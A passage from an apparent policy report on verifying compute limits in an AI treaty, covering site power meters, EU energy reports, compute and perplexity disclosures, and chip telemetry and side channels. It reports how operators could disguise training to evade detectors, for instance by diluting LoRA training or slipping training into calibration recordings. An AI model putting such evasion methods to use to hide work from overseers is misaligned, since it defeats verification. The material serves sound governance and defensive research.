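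With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day. They set the daily false-alarm limit at 0.1% and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliance.

The researchers also tested eight ways to disguise a training run, assuming the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. Most failed even when they slowed training severely. The most effective one escaped detection for a full day in 13% of simulated runs. In a real training experiment, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings. That experiment used a model with 30 million parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards. If large models need a similar amount of extra compute,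 an operator would have to nearly double the compute for a secret run to get a modest chance of hiding it.

### What the simulations leave uncertain

All the detection rates come from synthetic data, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The training half of the simulation is fairly well supported, since it uses a model that Ko and Zhu built to study power grid stability, with values from published measurements. The inference half has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from what is known about how inference software schedules requests, and did not check it against real power readings.

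This matters most for false alarms, since the threshold depends on what ordinary inference looks like. The H100 profiles published by Vercellino and colleagues are detailed enough to test part of the inference model. But they come from the chips' own sensors, during jobs on at most 16 servers, so they cannot show what reaches the meter of a large site. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure many chips with an external meter. Their existing tests on one Nvidia A100 are a poor substitute, because a single chip never has to wait for others, and its power rose and fell rhythmically by only about 0.4%.

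The method also cannot establish what causes the rhythm it detects. Processing documents in bulk is inference, but it may repeat the same steps regularly enough to resemble training. The chips' power management can also produce a slow oscillation. If the treaty allows small training runs, they will have a rhythm too, and the detector cannot measure a run's size. An alarm therefore justifies questions or, at most, an inspection. The test did not cover training that does not keep its chips in step or whose rhythm falls outside the frequencies searched.

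### Exposing less than the full record

A full record of half-second readings would reveal much more to a rival than whether training took place. It would show when a run started, to the second, every crash and restart, and the length of each training step, which is a clue to the batch size. It would still expose far less than a probe on a single chip.

A sealed meter could run the detection software and report only "alarm" or "no alarm" for each five-minute period. The verifier would then receive 288 one-bit answers a day instead of 172,800 power readings. Combining them into one daily answer would expose even less, but the verifier would learn of a violation later.

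Setting up such a meter would disclose some extra information. Kimpson and colleagues say a real verifier would have to set the threshold using the site's own data, such as readings from periods known to contain no training. It would also need to learn which rhythms come from the site's equipment. The parties could do this once, inside the sealed device or through a neutral agency, and then delete the readings.

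### Energy reports in the European Union

Some governments already collect energy data from individual data centres. In the EU, operators must report every year on each site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The European Commission receives the site's location and owner, its total energy use, the energy used for computing, its water use and the cooling data described above. It also receives the capacity of the servers and the volume of data entering and leaving the site. The reports do not include the number of AI chips, but anyone who had that number from a treaty declaration could combine it with the reported energy use to work out the average power per chip over the year.

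The Commission can see the figures for every site, and each member state can see those for sites in its own territory. Both must treat the figures as commercially confidential. The public can see totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The database shows averages for a type or size of data centre only if the group contains at least three sites. That minimum does not apply to national totals, so the total for a country with only one reporting site would be that site's own figure.

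DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, had asked for such protection, calling for rules to prevent the disclosure of confidential business information. Journalists have challenged the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, says in *Data Centre Silence* (2026) that reporters requested the data for individual sites in all 27 member states. The newsroom then took the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

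The EU is moving towards publishing a little more. On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a regulation that would rate individual data centres, with the first labels due in 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to scrutinise it. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged members of the European Parliament to object because the new rules keep the confidentiality clause.

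A label would expose a range for the site's PUE. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), sets class A at a PUE of up to 1.15 and class B at up to 1.25. The example site, at 1.2, would be in class B. If the final bands are the same, a rival who already knew the site's total power and chip count could narrow its power per chip to between 1.12 and 1.22 kilowatts.

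The European rules show that operators can tolerate giving a regulator annual figures for each site, even while they resist publication. The rules are a weaker precedent for giving the same figures to a rival state, and they do not extend to detailed load data. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose such data because they consider it business-sensitive.

Confidentiality also protects annual totals less than it seems to. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, December 2026) published estimates of energy and water use for thousands of European data centre projects despite official secrecy. A verifier that received the exact annual figures would mainly replace estimates with measurements. Half-second readings, by contrast, would be new to almost everyone outside the company.

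## Reports of total training compute

Chip counts and power meters put only loose bounds on how much training a developer has done. A treaty that caps training compute would probably also require developers to report the total for each large run, such as 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure contains no code, data or weights, but developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A rival can combine the figure with the finished model's test scores to estimate how good the developer's methods are.

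### Inferring efficiency from compute

A model's capability depends roughly on the product of two quantities, which researchers call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Anyone can test a public model. If two models get similar scores, their effective compute should be about equal, so the developer that used less training compute has the more efficient methods.

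Suppose developer A trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and developer B needed 9 × 10^26 to reach the same score. A is then about three times as efficient, so B learns that A's methods would let it train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or a better one with the same amount. The size of the gap helps B decide how much to spend on research, on hiring A's staff or on spying, even though B doesn't learn what the methods are.

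Capability follows training compute closely under controlled conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular tests improves with training compute. The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens (fragments of text) to parameters. Rival developers may differ in this ratio and in many other ways.

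The inferred efficiency also doesn't show where A's advantage comes from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training methods from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget, the newer data were worth 12 times as much compute and the newer methods 3.7 times. If the same holds at the frontier, A's advantage is more likely to come from its data than from its architecture. But the largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26.

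### How large the error is

Test scores are imprecise. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, on which OpenAI's o3 model scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Models that do not reason at length before answering have gained about 6 points a year. A rough conversion shows what the interval means in compute:

1. The training compute of the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year.
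2. For language models up to 2023, the best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.
3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, so one index point corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

The interval around o3's score then corresponds to nearly a factor of two in either direction. If two models have independent errors of this size, the error in their efficiency ratio is a factor of about 2.5, so the threefold gap between A and B would only just exceed it.

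The uncertainty grows if the models differ in age. The estimate of eight months has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to progress of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The gains that Patel and Han found multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, near the bottom of that range. If A released its model a year after B, its threefold advantage might reflect unusually fast progress, or it might be less than the industry's average progress over that year.

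Reinforcement learning distorts the comparison more. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results on practice tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 6 points a year, 22 points would be more than three years of progress. A compute report that covered only pretraining would therefore make o3's developer look much more efficient than it was.

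A model's test scores also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. On many reasoning tests, a model that solves 20% of the problems can solve about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. A rival comparing two models has to decide how much inference compute to allow each, and can't work that out from the training total.

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) makes a developer look more efficient than it is, because the reported total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Training a model for particular benchmarks has a similar effect, since it raises the score more than general ability. A rival can partly correct for benchmark training by writing new tests, but it may have no way to find out whether the developer used distillation.

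### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model and reported in an accompanying technical report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

The report also gave the size of the model and of its dataset, so outsiders could estimate the compute with a standard formula:

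training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This is about 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its peak with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy calculations.

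Analysts could also compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier after training it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 did as well or better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, with less than a tenth of the compute. Because DeepSeek had published the architecture, analysts could see the main reason for the difference. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters. If DeepSeek had released only the chip-hours, rivals would have known that V3 took far less compute, but not why.

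Readers of DeepSeek's training compute total for V3 didn't learn how much the company had spent on earlier research and failed experiments, which the total excluded. They also didn't learn how many chips it owned or which sources its data came from. The total also excluded the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning.

Many commentators nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of catching up with American developers, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's usual yearly improvement. Analysts disagreed about how unusual DeepSeek's efficiency was, even though they had an exact figure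 and an open model.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number for developers to share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

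According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for similar stepwise limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve and discussed the weaknesses of the measure.

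Publishing perplexity alongside compute would expose efficiency more directly than benchmark scores do. Pretraining compute lowers the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) predictably, and reinforcement learning, long reasoning and practice on benchmarks do not affect the published figure. Suppose a developer's old methods reach a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 FLOP and 0.80 with 10^26, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.10. A new model, also trained with 10^26 FLOP, reaches 0.77. The old methods would have needed about twice as much compute (10^0.3 times) to lower the loss by the extra 0.03, so efficiency has roughly doubled. An error of 0.01 in the loss would change that estimate by only about 26%.

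Outsiders who don't know how much compute a developer used cannot tell whether a model improved because training became more efficient or because it used more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objected that ordinary causes could explain the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and might then have applied two years of research together with several increases in scale. The compute totals for the 13 models in OpenAI's data would do much to settle the dispute, but competitors would learn the answer too.

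Comparisons between companies are harder because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 320 tokens and has 0.70. The second model predicts the passage less well, because its total is 224 (320 × 0.70) and the first model's is 200 (250 × 0.80), even though its score per token is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would distort the scores of Anthropic's models in this way, because they use many more tokens per word. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

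The training data also affect the result. OpenAI measures its models on text from its own codebase, which favours a model trained on a lot of similar code. For this reason, Patel and Han did not use loss to compare models trained on different datasets. A verifier could test each model on several kinds of text, but the pattern of results would give clues about the data mixture. An unusually low loss on Chinese legal documents, for example, would suggest that the developer had many of them.

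The recent disclosures exposed more than a general trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Competitors could conclude that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Omitting unreleased models from the chart would avoid that exposure, but a treaty verifier would probably care most about those models.

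Perplexity is also an incomplete basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on capability (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would stop the weaker model first. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

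A developer could also make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter "Z" could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. They expect subtler versions of this trick, so auditors might have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, which would expose far more sensitive information than the reported loss does.

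### Exact figures and thresholds

To check compliance with a compute cap, a verifier needs to know only whether the total exceeds the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, developer A used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its rival B used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for an equally capable model. Before A reports, B thinks that A's total, if compliant, is equally likely to fall in any of 20 equal steps on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. In this example, an "exact" figure is one that identifies the correct step, which is accurate enough for estimating efficiency.

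| Format | A's report | What B infers about A's efficiency | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 3 × 10^25 | About 3 times B's | 4.3 bits |
| Order of magnitude | 10^25 to 10^26 | Between 0.9 and 9 times B's | 1 bit |
| Threshold | Below 10^26 | At least 0.9 times B's | 0 bits |
| Cryptographic proof of the threshold | Below 10^26, with proof | At least 0.9 times B's | 0 bits |

The order of magnitude settles compliance only because the cap, as a power of ten, falls on the border between two bands.

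A threshold report has zero exposure because it reveals only whether A complied with the compute cap, but that answer can still be valuable to a rival. Suppose B needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a comparable model before the cap came into force. If A reports using less than 10^26 FLOP, B can infer that A is at least nine times as efficient. The more capable A's model is, the more a rival learns from a low threshold.

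On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers, though it could not see their figures.

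Outsiders immediately used the statement to revise their guesses about the models. In a LessWrong discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov combined it with the price of Anthropic's service. He lowered his estimate of the parameters that the Opus 4 models use per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, and halved his estimate of the chips used to train them. McCandlish said "most" without specifying which models fall below the threshold, so these are still guesses, but a competitor with better information could narrow them further.

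Nesov also had to guess whether the operations used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A treaty would have to specify the number format and whether the total includes compute used for reinforcement learning, abandoned runs and generating training data with other models. Clear rules make cheating harder, but they also make the reports more useful to rivals, because the totals become comparable.

A cap low enough to constrain developers would make exact compute totals less valuable to rivals. If everyone trained close to 10^26 FLOP, rivals could guess each total without a report and infer that the developer with the most capable model was the most efficient. Exact totals are more sensitive when the cap is high and developers' compute use varies widely below it. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10^25.

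A cryptographic proof can show that a total is below the cap without giving anyone the figure. In one common design, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. It locks the total C in a cryptographic commitment.
2. It subtracts C from the cap T and writes the difference in binary, with a fixed number of digits. With a cap of 100 units and a total of 83, the difference is 17, or 0010001.
3. It commits to each digit separately and proves that every one is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
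4. It proves that the digits add up to T − C. A sum of such digits cannot be negative, so C cannot exceed T.

Some commitments can also be added together without being opened. A developer could commit to the compute used at each site and prove that the sum is below the cap, without revealing how it divided the run among the sites.

The proof covers only the number the developer committed to, so a developer that used 500 units could commit to 83 and still produce a valid proof. Proving every calculation of a training run cryptographically would take far more computing than the run itself, so the verifier needs other evidence that the figure is true, such as signed readings from the chips or a repeat of some of the work. A neutral agency that inspected the records and announced only "below" or "above" would be simpler, but the developer would have to trust it with the exact figure.

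## Readings from individual chips

Readings from individual chips can help back up a reported compute total. They can show which chips were busy and whether they were training a model. They are also taken closer to the computation than readings from a site's meter. Security researchers have used similar signals to recover the architecture of models and, in one small case, weights.

### Counters and probes

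Nvidia's chips contain sensors and counters that help owners keep the chips running. A standard software library collects the readings, which engineers call telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026): power draw, temperature, memory used, the speeds of two internal clocks, how busy the processor and the memory were, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

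A verifier can instead use its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current's magnetic field 10 million times a second. The coil detects only changes in the current, so unlike the chip's own counters, it cannot measure the chip's average power.

The two instruments differ most in who could falsify their readings. The operator controls the software that reads the counters, so it could invent the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them with a built-in key and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. A cloud customer can disguise the work but cannot forge the counter readings, because the provider controls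 the host computer.

An operator cannot forge the probe's readings without touching the probe. But the operator has to let the verifier install it inside the servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably have to monitor it on site constantly.

### Recognising training

During inference, a model only runs forwards, from input to output. Training also runs a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the weights, then adjusts them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

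Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using about 117 chip-hours. The jobs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video rendering. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time, and nearly as accurate with 5 seconds of readings. When they left one type of chip out of the examples, the classifier's accuracy on that type was at least 99.4% for undisguised work.

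However, a verifier could not act on every alarm, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods in which no training took place. At that rate, a single chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier would have to combine many results, as with the site's meter.

The researchers also tried 20 ways of disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on the disguise. The most effective disguise on a single chip mixed occasional training into a long stream of inference. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the new version detected only 42.6% of this training. The tests used at most eight chips, while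 a frontier training run uses thousands.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that measures electric current to make 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen public language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. When they kept only one sample in 256, reducing the rate from 10 million samples a second to about 38,000, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Most of the samples were unnecessary because nearly all the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second.

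The thinning test used only honest recordings. The full-rate classifier caught between 48% and 88% of diluted LoRA training. Detection rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current while the chip updates its weights. The update takes about a twentieth of a second, so readings taken once a second would not show it. A finer signal therefore helps against a determined cheat, but they did not test how well the rule works on thinned recordings.

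The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported speeds. Diluted LoRA is a bigger threat to an inference-only rule than to a compute cap, because it adapts an existing model and leaves most of its weights fixed.

### Checking against declared work

Both classifiers learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records the work the operator declares and flags anything that differs from it. The recordings cover 23.4 hours on one H200, at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling.

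The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, although it had not learned from any examples of training. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training in declared inference, and the check detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during real inference is still uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 monitored chips.

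The reference recordings are the monitor's weak point. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor may raise alarms almost continuously whenever that work runs, which makes the mistake obvious. A dishonest operator can cause a failure that is harder to notice. In one test, mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of calibration recordings hid the best-disguised training run from the monitor without causing extra alarms on declared work. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work known to be forbidden.

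Checking against declarations also exposes more information than recognising training does. The operator must tell the verifier about every kind of work its chips do, let the verifier observe a sample of each, and repeat the process when the work changes. In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was a single model with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial data centre may run hundreds of models for different customers. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. In the experiment, undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. An operator might therefore have to explain a confidential physics simulation to show that it was not training AI.

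One reason to consider accepting this exposure is that a classifier with 97% accuracy on its developers' recordings may do much worse on somebody else's. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled all the prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run completely.

### What similar signals have revealed

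A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as current or heat, that lets an observer infer the computation's content. Verifying compliance by reading a chip's power use relies on a side channel with the prover's consent. Other researchers have studied the same physical traces as a means of attack, and their results show what a verifier might learn beyond whether the prover complied.

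*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what the chip's own counters reveal. The researchers read only power and temperature, seven times a second, with ordinary user permissions. From two minutes of readings on an Nvidia A40, they identified the family of a public language model with 89% average accuracy. Within a family, they identified the number of layers or attention heads (units that relate the words of a text to one another) with 100% accuracy.

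These percentages come from only eight language models in four families. Half of the models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. Identifying one of eight equally likely models reveals at most three bits. The largest model had around three billion parameters. The method matches readings to a library of known models, so it would work better against a customer running a public model than against a developer with a secret one.

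Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used the radio emissions of five types of consumer graphics card to reconstruct 260 model architectures that were absent from their system's training data. The system correctly labelled the type of layer at 97.6% of time steps and estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly. It worked from up to six metres away, and also through walls. The target models, each running on one card, were mostly image-recognition networks and small language models. Accuracy in labelling layers fell to about 70% when the researchers trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on another. They left large language models that run on several chips to future work.

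A verifier's probe would be better placed than Xiao and colleagues' antenna. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues had already inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field of a graphics card's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). Gargiulo and Kulp measured the same field at the same kind of cable for verification.

Weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted them from a network of two small layers on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. They placed a probe directly at the exposed chip, took 20 billion samples a second and knew the network's inputs. They also detected some leakage from a language model running on a desktop graphics card a metre away, behind glass, but describe this work as exploratory. Neither result suggests that a verifier could read a frontier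 model's weights from a power cable.

Customers' text can leak by a different route, through the choices a mixture-of-experts model makes as it processes the text. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used these choices alone to recover 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They tested OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers.

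The routing choices carry more than enough information to identify each token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that they carry at most 206 bits per token, and picking one token from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18. But in their experiment, the observer was given the complete list of choices. They did not test whether anyone could obtain that list from power readings. They do cite earlier work that inferred it from a chip's performance counters, which record the chip's internal activity in more detail than the nine counters above. They advise operators to protect routing data as carefully as the text itself.

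### How private the telemetry is

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor never accesses weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers), so they call its telemetry "privacy-preserving". But someone could still infer some of this information from the readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred hyperparameters from two of the nine signals the monitor reads.

They took seven readings a second, but taking only one may not give much protection. The models in their tests differed in how much power they drew over two minutes and how quickly they warmed the chip, and both differences would show up in readings taken once a second. The memory counter also suggests a model's size, because it shows how much memory fills when the model loads. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes. This clue is weaker if the software reserves spare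 memory at the same time.

The nine counters protect text and weights well because they contain so little information. Even if each reading took up 32 bits, nine readings a second could carry at most 288 bits a second, while a busy chip may process thousands of tokens a second. A day's readings therefore could not contain the text the chip processed, whatever method an analyst used.

The nine counters are more fairly described as protecting content but revealing activity and some architecture. There is much less reason to call a current probe private.

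| Signal | Samples per second | Use in verification | What researchers have recovered from it or a similar signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine chip counters | 1 | Rahman and Tajdari: 98.2% accuracy | Not tested at this rate |
| Power and temperature | 7 | Not tested at this rate | Chaudhuri and colleagues: model family, layers and attention heads, among known models |
| Radio emissions | 10,000 after cleaning | None | Xiao and colleagues: architectures of unseen small models |
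| Supply current, thinned | 38,000 | Gargiulo and Kulp: 94.6% accuracy | Not tested at this rate |
| Supply current, full rate | 10 million | Gargiulo and Kulp: 97% accuracy | Maia and colleagues: network structure, from the field of a power cable |
| Emissions at the chip's surface | 20 billion | None | Horvath and colleagues: weights of a two-layer network |

Xiao and colleagues reconstructed whole architectures from radio emissions, using fewer samples a second than the thinned current recordings contain. Radio emissions and supply current are different signals, so comparing their sampling rates is only a rough guide. Thinning by a factor of 256 probably makes weights harder to recover, but there is no good reason to think it hides the architecture.

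### Collecting no more than the check needs

A verifier should not collect more detailed readings than its check requires. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that one reading per second may be enough for large training runs spread over many chips, if the readings are genuine. They did not test slower rates, which may also work. Faster readings are easier to justify when a treaty requires detecting small amounts of training on single chips.

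Taking fewer samples is not enough, because fast fluctuations then reappear in the record as false slow ones. Kimpson's equipment had no filter to prevent this, although the effect on the training recordings was tiny. An electronic filter between the coil and the recorder would remove the fast fluctuations before sampling. Because the filter is a physical part, both sides could inspect it, and no later software update could restore what it removes.

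Processing the readings on site reduces exposure much further. A five-second recording at full rate contains 50 million samples. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier condenses them into 30 numbers and then into one of three labels. The 30 numbers are still sensitive because one estimates how often the work repeats, which can indicate the length of a training step. As with the site's meter, a sealed device should therefore release only the label.

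If the verifier received a label for every chip every half-minute, it could still see when each job started, stopped and crashed. For an inference-only rule, it could instead receive one answer a day for the whole site. If the treaty allows small training runs, the device could report whether the number of chips training at once ever exceeded a limit.

The verifier may not need to monitor every chip either. Suppose a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips. If the verifier monitors 50 chips at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the run is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The other 99,950 chips expose nothing. This works only if the operator can't tell which chips to avoid. The verifier would therefore have to fit identical cases to many servers and leave most of the cases empty, or choose the chips afterwards and check signed counter readings that the operator has stored.

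Deleting the raw readings protects the prover against future methods of analysis, which may extract more from the same data. These methods have already improved. Maia and colleagues worked from a power cable in 2022, and Xiao and colleagues worked from several metres away in 2026. Deletion cannot undo what a verifier has already inferred, and the prover cannot easily confirm that no copy exists. Deletion is therefore most credible when the readings have never left the sealed device.

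Deleting the readings immediately would leave none to investigate after an alarm. The parties could instead store encrypted readings on site for a week or two, with each side holding one key, and open them only after an alarm. An innocent operator may want this as much as the verifier does, since the readings could clear the operator without a wider inspection.

### What cloud customers would expose

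When a data centre rents out its chips, the readings reveal information about its customers' work. Suppose a drug company in Basel rents 64 chips. The readings would show that the chips are busy from eight in the morning until six in the evening, Swiss time, and idle on public holidays. They would also show when the company switches from using a model to training one. An observer might identify the model it uses by comparing the readings with those of public models. If the chips suddenly ran around the clock for a month, a competitor who saw the readings could infer that a project had reached an important stage.

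The cloud provider can already see most of this, because it can read the counters on its own machines and knows the customer's name from the bill. A treaty check that the provider carries out itself would therefore expose little new information. Sending the raw readings to a foreign verifier would expose much more, even without customer names. For example, sixty-four chips that start and stop together clearly belong to one customer, and the hours they run suggest that customer's time zone.

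Providers sometimes divide one chip among several customers, who can then use its sensors to learn about one another's models. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU technology gives each customer separate memory and processing units, but the power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip. Chaudhuri and colleagues studied this threat and identified the family of a neighbour's model with 89% average accuracy, even while other work ran on the chip. They recommend giving only administrators access to the sensors. The provider could still collect the readings under that rule, so a verifier could still receive its answer.

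Access to chip readings can widen quickly. In December 2025, Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software as an optional tool for keeping chips healthy and efficient, but cloud companies outside the United States must now install it. A program on each server sends Nvidia's cloud service readings on power, utilisation, temperature, the connections between chips, and the wider network. Nvidia also collects anonymous data about faults from all the machines that use the software.

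A company under American jurisdiction then holds the readings. A Malaysian cloud provider with Chinese customers, for example, would give an American company a continuous record of when those customers' chips were busy. Anonymous fault data are less sensitive, although a fault that appears on thousands of chips at once could reveal that a large job has failed.

The same software includes a much narrower check. The chip signs a description of its built-in software, a service compares it with the expected values, and the result is pass or fail. A training check could take the same form, with the classifier running beside the chip and only its signed answer leaving the building.

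### When the telemetry is off

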